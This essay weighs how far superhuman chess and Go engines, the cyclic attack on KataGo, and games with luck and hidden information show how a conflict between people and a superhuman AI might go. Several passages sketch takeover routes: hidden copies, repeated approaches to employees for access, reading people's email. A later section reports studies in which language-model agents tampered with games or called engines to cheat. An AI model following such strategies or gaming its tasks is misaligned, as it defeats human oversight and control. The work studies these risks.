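Once the attacker had found the method, a person could copy it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. He also beat KataGo and another top program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone, human or machine. In the chess handicap matches,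 the stronger player gave up material to make the game fair, whereas Pelrine gave the bot a handicap despite being the weaker player by any normal measure.

### Three defenses

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of fixing the flaw. One of their standards was that KataGo should not lose through blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid. They expected Go to be a favorable case for defense because the programs are already far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of moves, and a novice can learn to avoid the cyclic attack in minutes.

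As the first defense, Wu began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker could rarely beat the updated network, and it lost all 400 games of one test. But after the attacker trained further against that network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

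Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, wrote that the early fix was incomplete because it mostly improved play in positions a few moves away from the capture. An attacker who made the loss inevitable much earlier could probably still win. Another post in the thread mentions a middling amateur, ranked 5 kyu, who had reported using the flaw successfully.

Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had been through at least twice as much of this defensive training. The attackers still won, and one found a trick that didn't involve loops. Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo would give away two stones when it needed to capture one back, but the recapture was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that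 had seemed dead survived. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the research, KataGo's developer points out that the same shape is harmless in most real games. The network's predictions for these positions didn't change when the repetition rule changed, so it had apparently never learned that the rule could matter there.

For the second defense, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. They did this nine times. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat all the attackers it had faced, but the last attacker still won 59% of its games against the last version. A fresh attacker that had never faced any of the versions in between won 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

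The defense also made KataGo a weaker player. With equal search, the original version won 66% of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds.

The third defense was a different type of network. KataGo's networks were convolutional, so they mostly processed the board one small neighborhood at a time, and Wu had suggested that this might be why they misjudged large loops. The researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played at the level of the best humans. A retrained attacker beat it 78% of the time, again by using loops.

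| Defense | Attacker's method | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
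| Extra positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row has 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The last figure looks odd because the transformer had little training compared with KataGo, while its attacker started from the original attacker, which had already been trained for a long time. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

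The defenses made attacks harder. None of the later attackers matched the original's 97% win rate, and several did badly when KataGo searched deeply. But every defended program still lost to some attacker that a human beginner could have resisted.

KataGo's developer explains the pattern in *Beyond the Board*. Loops of stones come in a vast number of varieties. They can be large or small, with or without eyes, racing to capture another group or not, and some have another loop inside. An attacker that finds one variety that works has no reason to look for more, so each attacker exposes only one or two flaws. Training KataGo on those examples removes those flaws, and the next attacker finds others.

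### KataGo today

In the March 2026 interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still described the underlying problem as unsolved. There are too many combinations to cover, and the network can still fail given a large enough loop and the right complications.

Since then, KataGo's volunteer training project has moved to transformer networks, and in September it ended support for the older software. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of cyclic attacks on the new networks. The earlier transformer, though a much weaker program, is a reason to doubt that the change will fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues also mention another team's network that combined the two designs and was harder to attack but still vulnerable. A person who tried Pelrine's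 original method on today's KataGo would probably lose. A team that used thousands of processor-days to train a new attacker would have a good chance of finding a weakness, but this is a guess based on the older results.

### Stockfish's blocked positions

The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* uses flaws in chess engines to argue that flaws matter less than the Go results suggest. It shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to get through to the enemy king, so Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Chess players call this a fortress, and people who have just learned the rules can see that it is a draw. Stockfish scores it as clearly winning for White, and Leela does no better. Stockfish's score corrects itself only when its search reaches the 50-move rule, which makes the game a draw if each side plays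 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

The author and a friend once spent hours on a puzzle and concluded that the position was a draw because of a fortress about ten moves in. Stockfish did not evaluate it as a draw at first, but its evaluation changed to one as they stepped through the moves it suggested.

Stockfish still beats everybody, even though it doesn't understand every position better than its opponents do. The author expects the same of AI, and thinks a system could probably still take over the world if it were far better than people at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI.

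A commenter explained that the flaw has survived because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare in those games, and code to detect them hasn't added enough strength to be worth the complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this problem. The author suspected a deeper flaw, because people can solve some composed puzzles hundreds of moves long that engines can't.

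The post is right that dominance doesn't require perfection, and this is a sound answer to critics who conclude that an AI can't be dangerous because it gets some simple task wrong. But KataGo dominated Go in the same way until someone trained a program to look for its flaws. Stockfish's weakness with fortresses does little harm because a human has to survive long enough to build one, which is hard, and usually gets only a draw. But Pelrine could steer game after game against KataGo toward a loop that turned a hopeless position into a win.

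So we can infer little about who would win a conflict from a list of things that an AI does badly. People would need to steer the AI, despite its resistance, into a situation where a weakness would decide the outcome. Such a weakness might be found among flaws that rarely affect test results. The developers of both engines measured progress mainly in games between similar engines, so flaws that rarely lost a point in those games could remain. Companies that judge an AI by its average performance on common tasks could leave rare but serious flaws in it for the same reason.

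### What the attackers had

The attack on KataGo is the best evidence that a weaker side can beat a superhuman opponent without extra resources, but it depended on very favorable conditions.

Wang and colleagues had a copy of their opponent, KataGo. People might also have a copy of a superhuman AI, at least early on. The company that built it would have all of its internal settings, which is more than the researchers let their attacker use, and could search copies of it for weaknesses before any conflict began. KataGo plays the same way in practice as in a match, but an AI that could tell a test from a real conflict might behave differently in the test. An AI that escaped and kept learning would also become less and less like the copy.

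The Go results show roughly how quickly an attack developed against a copy of an AI goes out of date. The original attacker won almost no games against KataGo's updated network, and only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never played. People were better at applying the method to other programs because they understood why it worked. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with it, and others have used it against ELF OpenGo and several more top programs. An insight into how a whole family of AIs goes wrong would therefore help humanity much more than a trick that worked on one version.

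The attacker could also lose as often as it needed to. After about 90% of its training, it was still struggling against KataGo with search. If any of those defeats had been final, nobody would have discovered the cyclic attack. In a conflict that threatened humanity's survival, people could not count on a second attempt, so they would have to make their failed attempts beforehand, against copies of the AI. Without a good copy, they would have no safe way to practice.

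Finally, KataGo didn't learn during the contest. Pelrine could keep beating it with the same trick, and it changed only when Wu and the volunteers released a new network. Many AI systems today are also fixed between updates. Wu told Go Magic that people usually grasp the idea of a loop after a few examples, whereas a network needs to see a great many. But an AI that was superhuman at nearly everything would presumably learn from a mistake at least as well as people do, so it might lose to a trick only once. In that case, the first success would have to be decisive, for example by shutting the AI down.

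It is less clear what happens when both sides keep adapting. Tseng and colleagues think the balance favors attackers, although training the attackers in the nine-round arms race took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Each patch protected against the attacks it was trained on, but there was always another attack to find. They suggest testing a defender that updates itself while the attacker is still learning. A superhuman AI in a real conflict would probably be more like that defender than like KataGo.

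The Go results are more hopeful in one respect, because programs built by different teams all had trouble with loops, and Pelrine beat several of them with one method. Identical copies of an AI would also share the same weaknesses, though defenders sometimes count the ability to copy itself among an AI's main advantages. If people found a weakness in one copy, they could use it against all of them until the AI found out.

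People also needed an AI to show them how to exploit the flaw. Wu already knew that Go programs misjudged loops, but Pelrine learned the attack from a program. As with Barak and Edelman's AI helpers, people would depend on tools that were loyal and good enough at this job. But those tools might not have to be as capable as their opponent, since the attacking program was very bad at ordinary Go.

### People as the opponent

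An AI could search for weaknesses in people in the same way. It would have no exact copy of a human to practice on, but it could model human behavior from what people have written and done, much as the makers of the handicap chess engines used a network that imitates human play. It could also practice on real people, in ordinary conversations that nobody would recognize as practice.

A superhuman AI would also have many attempts. Suppose it needed one employee somewhere to give it access to a system, and each person it approached had only a 1% chance of agreeing. If the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in 500 attempts with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. But unlike copies of KataGo, people talk to each other and report suspicious requests, so the attempts may not be independent, and the hundredth person might already have heard a warning.

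People seem to be harder to fool than today's neural networks in some respects. Changes to an image that are too small to notice can make a computer misidentify it, and Tseng and colleagues note that researchers suspect that people are highly resistant to such tricks. But they also cite a 2023 study in which subtle changes to images influenced human perception. Nobody has been able to search a human mind as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues searched KataGo, so we don't know whether people have a weakness like its trouble with loops.

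Organizations often learn more slowly than the people who work in them. A bank's security procedure or a government's chain of command may stay the same for years, and an AI could study it for as long as it needed before doing anything that gave people a reason to change it.

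## Whether fixed rules and limited moves hold the stronger side back

Stockfish can only make legal chess moves, and its opponent can rely on that. An AI that studied a bank's security procedure would be preparing a kind of move that no chess engine can make. Critics and defenders of the chess analogy agree that a real conflict would have no such fixed rules, but they disagree about which side this would help.

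Critics think that engines are strong because the rules of their games are fixed. Mind Matters (2020), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, argues that in games such as checkers, chess and Go "the map is the territory", meaning that nothing exists beyond the pieces, the board and the rules. The writer George Gilder, whom the site quotes, points out that a given arrangement of stones in Go always leads to the same results. An engine can therefore learn from millions of games against itself and use the lessons against a person. A general has to work from a model of the world that leaves things out, and practice inside a bad model can teach the wrong lessons.

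Defenders of the analogy think the rules mainly protect the weaker player. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of chess. In "logical" chess, the rules are the laws of physics, and the universe contains only the board and two players. In real-world chess, you can also bribe your opponent, drug them or rearrange the pieces when they look away. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees, sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated, and getting whatever a win was supposed to bring in some other way. A much smarter player would presumably be better at finding such options, so removing the rules should make the result more certain.

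Fixed rules limit what the stronger player can do, but they also let it calculate the consequences of its moves. A real conflict removes the limits and makes the consequences harder to calculate, and it isn't obvious which change affects the stronger side more.

### From tic-tac-toe to chess

Every game has a skill ceiling, the result that perfect play would achieve. The ceiling is very low in tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

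Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The best humans had already come close to playing perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the longtime world champion, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years.

Chess has roughly $10^{44}$ positions, and nobody has proved what perfect play leads to, but engine results suggest a draw. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 without losing a game, but 72 of the 100 games were draws. Today's best engines draw so reliably from the normal starting position that tournament organizers choose lopsided openings to get more wins.

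Even then, the scores stay close. In *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, Uski posted the standings from the semifinal of an engine championship in January 2026. After 52 games each, Stockfish led with 30 points, and Leela was last of the six engines with 23. Stockfish had therefore won only eight more games than it had lost, which corresponds to a lead of about 54 rating points over its average opponent. At most 44 of its games (85%) were draws.

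Humans remain far below this level. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says that its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, with a day for each move. Nobody has played this match. A team with that much time would surely have a better chance of a draw than one grandmaster at normal speed, but AlphaZero would still be the favorite.

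No opponent, however strong, can do better against you than perfect play would, but this limit protects you only if you can play almost perfectly yourself. An ordinary adult can do that in tic-tac-toe and never has to lose. Marion Tinsley came close enough in checkers that he almost never lost. A grandmaster is much further from perfect play in chess, so the limit gives little protection against Stockfish. In a conflict with AI, the protection would likewise depend on how close people are to playing perfectly.

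### A ceiling nobody has measured

Defenders believe that people are very far from it. *Rich domain*, a short Arbital entry on AI alignment, calls a domain "rich" if it has too many irregular strategies for us to search and if what we know of its workings doesn't let us rule much out. The entry ranks logical tic-tac-toe as the narrowest domain, followed by logical chess and logical Go. Real-world tic-tac-toe is richer than all of these because its players and equipment are part of the real world. The entry gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

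The example shows that we don't know where the ceiling is, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. For nearly any superhuman AI, Arbital recommends assuming a modest probability, at least one in three, that people could not foresee all of the AI's strategies.

Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) makes fun of people who think the limit of ability is just above their own level. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes he is in the top tier because he can't think of any chess ideas he doesn't know. A visiting master beats him easily while editing an essay and playing two other people. Humman learns nothing from the loss and later insists that nothing can be smarter than a human. His neighbor Tessa replies that the width of a woman's hips limits the size of a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, whereas a machine could be as large as a building and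 run on nuclear power.

Those are good reasons to doubt that human thinking is the best possible, but they don't show how much results would improve with better thinking. The master is also sure Humman knows many things he doesn't, though not about chess, and he says one player can be "just better" in chess because it is a smaller universe than the Earth. This helps the critics, because in a wider contest the weaker side is more likely to know something useful.

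The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues, as titotal does, that some situations are too hard for any intelligence. It considers an AI a hundred times smarter than people at everything, playing StarCraft, a computer game in which players build bases and armies in real time. The author thinks great human players would probably win consistently if the AI started 30 seconds late. Even if the AI thought a hundred times faster, its game would run at the same speed. An AI trying to conquer the world would be like a StarCraft player with one worker on a map already full of human bases.

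The essay also claims that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex. This can't be a general rule, since intelligence matters much more in chess than in tic-tac-toe. It might be true beyond some level of complexity, once chance and chaos matter more, but nobody has shown where that level is. The 30-second figure is a guess too, and experts who guessed what handicap would be safe against a chess engine were badly wrong.

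The point about time is stronger. Suppose a project takes ten years, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments and construction. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would still need just over five years. If waiting took up only a tenth of the time, the AI would need just over one year. Tessa answers a similar objection by saying that human inventors have often taken perhaps a decade longer than necessary to have the next idea. She also mentions an AI that designed new bacteria-infecting viruses, some of which worked on the first try. Better thinking can therefore remove some of the waiting, but nobody knows how much.

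Physical laws are also rules, and no player can break them. *Strong uncontainability*, another entry on AI alignment, argues that it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the real laws of the universe, but also that we understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives another example, in which chaos magnifies tiny uncertainties that no amount of thinking can remove.

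There is a limit to what an AI could do in real life, though nobody knows where it is. But the limits we know best may not rule out much that an AI would need in a conflict. For example, an AI that needed gold could not make it from lead by chemistry, but chemistry would not prevent it from stealing some.

### More options and worse predictions

A toy calculation shows how the two effects of removing the rules combine. Suppose that each side chooses among $n$ options whose values follow a bell curve, and picks the one that looks best. Let $r$ be the side's accuracy, meaning the correlation between how good an option looks and how good it is. Let $m_n$ be the average value of the best of the $n$ options, in standard deviations above the mean. In the simplest version of this model, the option that a side picks is worth $r \times m_n$ on average, so the stronger side's lead is

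$$(r_{\text{strong}} - r_{\text{weak}}) \times m_n$$

With 20 options, $m_n$ is 1.87, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. The accuracies below are invented.

| Options | Stronger side's accuracy | Weaker side's accuracy | Stronger side's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The first row represents a board game. The second is the defenders' case, in which each side has more options and judges them as well as before. In the third, both sides lose a third of their accuracy because the world is harder to predict, but the stronger side still gains overall. The last row is the critics' case, in which only the stronger side gets worse, because it has lost the exact rules it depended on, and its lead shrinks by more than half.

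Mathematics helps to separate the two effects, because its rules are fixed but its moves are practically unlimited. A proof can introduce any idea, as long as each step follows from the ones before. AI does very well at mathematics. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), a paper mainly about cheating by AI agents, mentions that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. So AI evidently doesn't need a short list of moves. Fixed rules may matter more, since AI has only recently caught up with the best humans in forecasting, which has no such rules, whereas engines passed them in chess long ago.

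Chess engines can't adapt to a change of rules. If two players agreed halfway through a game that knights now moved like kings, a beginner would adjust at once, but Stockfish would keep using the old rules until somebody rewrote it. An AI that was better than people at nearly everything would adjust too, but that conclusion rests on line 5 of the argument, which assumes such an AI, and chess engines provide no evidence for it.

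The weaker side can also improve its accuracy. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argues that AI helps the underdog. Fabiano Caruana, one of the grandmasters who lost to Leela at knight odds, says computers have helped Black, who has the disadvantage of moving second, by showing that some moves once considered unplayable are fine. The article suggests that planning tools could likewise find good options for the weaker side in a war. In a conflict with AI, humans would again need loyal AI helpers to do this.

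### Changing the contest

Some of the options on Arbital's list are moves within the contest, such as playing a chess move because it is likely to fool this particular opponent. Others, such as bribing the referee, change the contest itself, including who takes part, what counts as winning and whether the game continues.

Changing the contest depends less on skill than on control of whatever the contest runs on. Someone who can't play chess can still end Stockfish's game by unplugging the computer. At first, people would have this kind of control over an AI. They could decline to build it, reduce the stakes by keeping it away from important systems, or switch it off. A chess player who closes the laptop loses by leaving the game, but in a conflict over humanity's survival, switching off the AI would count as a win.

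One person can decline a game of chess, but declining to build a dangerous AI works only if everyone able to build it declines. Switching it off works only while people can reach all of its copies. People might also give up control voluntarily. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective thought this was more likely than a conquest by robots. He imagined people handing over one decision after another until they were as helpless without AI as people today would be without electricity.

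The AI, too, could decline to fight. Another reader thought it would do better to find a safe niche, because conquering the world would be dangerous and expensive and bring it few benefits.

The power to change the contest therefore favors whichever side has control when the conflict begins, which may not be the smarter side. Skill matters more for keeping control or taking it.

### AI agents that broke the rules

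Experiments with language models show that an AI might not treat the rules of a game as limits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites two from 2025. In a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, models told to win sometimes exploited the setup instead of playing properly. The other used tic-tac-toe. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that each experiment covered only one toy setting.

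*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) gave three models a description of a tic-tac-toe position in which the opponent threatened to complete two lines at once, so no legal move could save the game. Averaged over six versions of the instructions, o1 proposed tampering with the game 17.5% of the time, r1 27.5% and o3-mini 37.1%. None did so without an instruction about how to play. When told to always find a creative way to win, the three models averaged 77%. They only said what they would do, since there was no real game to tamper with.

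In one version, the models were told never to consider a move that would lead to a loss. In more than half of these trials, the model quit because it couldn't win.

Phan and colleagues tested newer agents in working games of chess and Go. The agents started from favorable positions against Stockfish or KataGo, which the researchers presented to them as other AI models. The instructions described the games as a test of playing ability but didn't explicitly forbid help from an engine. The researchers counted a game as cheating if the agent asked an engine for help or tried to tamper with the game or the opponent, whether or not the attempt worked.

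| Agent | Games with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |

These rates depend heavily on how the test is worded. Phan and colleagues also repeated another researcher's chess test, which asked agents to beat the best chess programs. GPT-6 Astra used an engine in 90% of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed one sentence to make the test about playing ability against "other players", the rates fell to 15% and zero. Neither agent cheated in the main chess test when reminded not to, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of its games after the same reminder.

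Training also affects how often models exploit loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using customer service, programming and other tasks. The trained models exploited loopholes 32% to 170% more often.

A rule restrains an AI only if something enforces the rule or the AI has learned to respect it. Stockfish never cheats because its program can only make chess moves. An agent with access to files and other programs has more options, and some agents use them even after a warning. This supports the defenders' claim that a capable AI in a real conflict might do things that nobody writing rules for the conflict had anticipated.

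The experiments provide little evidence about who would win. The researchers deliberately left opportunities to cheat, nobody tried to stop the agents, and failed attempts counted as much as successful ones. The agents were also the weaker players, since language models are far worse at chess than Stockfish. They went outside the game to get help from an engine, much as Lee suggests a person should. In these games, the weaker side stood to gain from ignoring the rules, and Stockfish could respond only with another chess move. A superhuman AI would have other ways to respond to people who tried the same thing.

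## How hidden information and luck change the odds

Chess and Go have no hidden information or luck. A real conflict would involve both, and a critic could argue that this gives the weaker side chances that nobody gets against Stockfish. Whether it does depends on what is uncertain, how long the conflict lasts and who has the hidden information.

### Secrets, unknowns and dice

A conflict can be uncertain in three ways, which people often confuse. Some facts are hidden from only one side, such as the cards in a poker player's hand or the location of a computer where an AI has stored a copy of itself. Others are hidden from both sides, such as an undiscovered flaw in a power grid's software. Some events are a matter of chance, such as a roll of the dice or a storm that cuts off a data center.

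Chance tends to help the side that is behind, since it can change a result that skill would have decided. A secret helps the side that has it. Unlike a future dice roll, a fact that nobody knows can be discovered, so it works like chance only until someone finds it. A superhuman AI that was better at research than humans would probably be the first to find an unknown flaw in the power grid, and the flaw would then be one of its secrets.

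A game can have imperfect information without dice. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. This hidden information still introduces luck, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Strong Stratego players have to make many choices at random, because an opponent could exploit a predictable pattern. As a result, competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess.

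Fog of War chess is a more extreme case. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. The game has no dice, but *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) notes that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to someone who moved at random, because the best strategy sometimes leaves the king open to a queen that the player can't see.

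### Skill plus luck

A simple model shows how much luck can matter. Suppose that each side's result is its skill plus a random amount, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The stronger side is ahead in skill by $d$. The difference between the two random amounts has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, so the stronger side wins with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

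where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Lead in skill | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.2s | 56% |
| 1s | 76% |
| 2s | 92% |
| 3s | 98% |

Professional baseball is near the top of this table. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) estimated how often the better of two randomly chosen teams would win a single game at a neutral site. The typical figure was 56% in baseball and 67% in basketball.

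"Skill" in this model has to cover everything a side can rely on, including its resources and its secrets. If people began a conflict with nearly all the world's armies and power stations, they might be the stronger side overall, and luck would then help the AI.

The side that is behind should want luck to play a larger part. If the stronger side leads by $3s$, the weaker side wins only 1.7% of the time, but if it could double $s$ by taking wild gambles, it would win 14% of the time. The stronger side can try to reduce $s$ again by preparing carefully and keeping reserves. Critics who think that human affairs soon become unpredictable in effect claim that $s$ is large whatever either side does.

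### One battle or a long war

Luck matters less when a contest has many rounds and the total decides the winner. If the stronger side gains an average of $0.2s$ per round, its expected lead after 100 rounds is $20s$. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the random variation in the lead grows only tenfold, to about $14s$. The stronger side's chance of winning rises from 56% in one round to 92% over 100.

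This assumes that luck in one round has nothing to do with luck in the next. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, tested that assumption on 72,576 maps (the units of a match) of professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game. A team that wins a round gets money for better weapons in the next, so the rounds are linked. If the correlation between rounds is $\rho$, then $N$ rounds are worth only

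$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Parshakov estimated a correlation of about 0.074, which makes a 15-round half worth only about seven independent rounds. The next table applies the same correlation to a side with a lead of $0.2s$ per round.

| Rounds | Chance of winning, independent rounds | Chance of winning, linked rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 67% | 64% |
| 100 | 92% | 69% |
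| 400 | 99.8% | 70% |

The stronger side's chance of winning the linked contest never rises above about 70%, however long the contest lasts, because some of the luck is shared by all the rounds and never cancels out. A war could easily contain luck of this kind. For example, if people happened to find an AI's hidden copies in the first week, that would affect everything afterward.

Even when rounds are independent, the better side can need many of them to come out on top. Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball would need playoff series of about 75 games to favor the best teams as reliably as basketball's playoffs do. According to *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), for the best team in a league to reliably finish first, the number of times each team plays every other must grow in proportion to the number of teams.

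A conflict with AI could be a single contest or a long series of them. If an AI had only one attempt to seize control, because people would shut it down for good if it failed, luck would give the weaker side its best chance. If AI and people instead competed for years over money, influence and computing power, even a small edge could be enough for the AI to win.

In another possible conflict, the AI has to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working. If people shut the AI down after its first failure, its chance of winning stays at 10%. If its failures go unnoticed and it makes 20 independent attempts, its chance rises to $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The consequences of a failure can therefore matter more than the amount of luck in each attempt.

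The stronger side may also be able to choose between one decisive contest and many small ones. An AI with a small lead should choose many small ones, while people who realized they were falling behind would do better to force a decisive contest early. Luck therefore protects people less than the figures for a single contest suggest, unless they notice the danger in time.

### What the model leaves out

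The formula requires a value for $d$, but nobody knows how far ahead a superhuman AI would be in a conflict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its lead is $3s$ and a 50% chance that the sides are equal. The AI then has a 74% chance of winning one contest. Adding rounds can't raise this above 75%, because a longer contest doesn't help the AI if the sides are equal. In chess, thousands of rated games have removed most of the uncertainty about $d$.

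A bell curve also makes very large upsets extremely rare. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, allow for them by supposing that pure chance decides a fraction $\alpha$ of contests, whatever the difference in skill. The stronger side then wins with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

where $p$ is its chance when skill matters. If $\alpha$ is 10%, even an infinitely skilled player loses one contest in 20. Jerdee and Newman found little sign of this extra luck in most sports and games. They found more of it in social hierarchies, where even large underdogs sometimes win a challenge for dominance. Those hierarchies included monkeys, mice and hyenas, so they are hardly a guide to a war with AI, but they do show that a pattern found in games may not hold elsewhere.

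The model also uses a single number for each side's skill, as Elo ratings do, so it can't represent the circle between KataGo, its attacker and human players. It also keeps the lead fixed, although either side could learn during the conflict.

### Superhuman play with hidden cards and pieces

Poker was the first major test of whether AI could beat the best humans at a game that combines hidden information with chance. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, which played four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard forced bet). Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the total as $1,766,250 in chips, or about $15 a hand. Each player started every hand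 with $20,000 in chips.

Treating the hands as independent, Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result arising by luck at 0.0002. That figure implies that Libratus's edge per hand was only about 1% as large as the typical random swing in a hand. With that edge, it would have been behind after 1,000 hands more than a third of the time and after 10,000 hands about 15% of the time, so a short match could easily have suggested that the humans were better.

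Libratus also improved during the match. Each night it computed replies to some of the bet sizes the professionals had used most that day, so their search for weaknesses helped it fix those weaknesses. KataGo, by contrast, did not change while people exploited it.

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. A Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in over $10^{33}$ ways. An earlier industrial effort had cost millions of dollars without producing a program better than the top humans. In 2025 Sokota and colleagues' program Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him.

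Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess beat the top-ranked human 16–4. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an AI that did the same in Generals.io, an online war game in which fog hides most of the map and only the starting layout depends on chance. The AI played the two strongest humans, who use the names Mithraaaa and shimatetsu.

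| Game | Human opponent | AI's wins, losses and draws | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15, 1, 4 | 85% |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Generals.io | Mithraaaa | 189, 67, 0 | 74% |
| Generals.io | shimatetsu | 32, 18, 0 | 64% |

So AI doesn't need perfect information to be superhuman. But the best humans won far more often than they would against Stockfish in ordinary chess. If every game is independent, Mithraaaa would have about a 12% chance of winning a best-of-five match. The results don't show how much of the humans' success is due to luck, since the programs may also have a smaller lead in skill than chess engines do.

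Like chess engines, all of these programs had exact rules to work with. Sokota and colleagues say that their methods make AI feasible for many decisions that a fast and accurate simulator can represent. A war between humanity and an AI probably can't be simulated that quickly and accurately.

### Who would know more

Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* notes that Stratego players can often gain an advantage by knowing more than their opponents, even with fewer pieces. The same could be true of an AI that started with few resources but could read people's plans.

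An AI that people used at work would see many of their emails, documents and meeting notes, and it could see more by breaking into other systems. To keep secrets, people could plan on paper and in person, but governments and companies around the world would then find it hard to organize a defense quickly.

An AI could also infer hidden information. Straka and colleagues found that one part of their AI's network seemed to track where the enemy's base was likely to be. After first contact with the enemy, but before the base came into view, this part focused on the correct one of the map's 64 blocks 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The AI had clues such as public totals of each player's army and land. In a real conflict, purchases, travel and electricity use might similarly reveal human plans.

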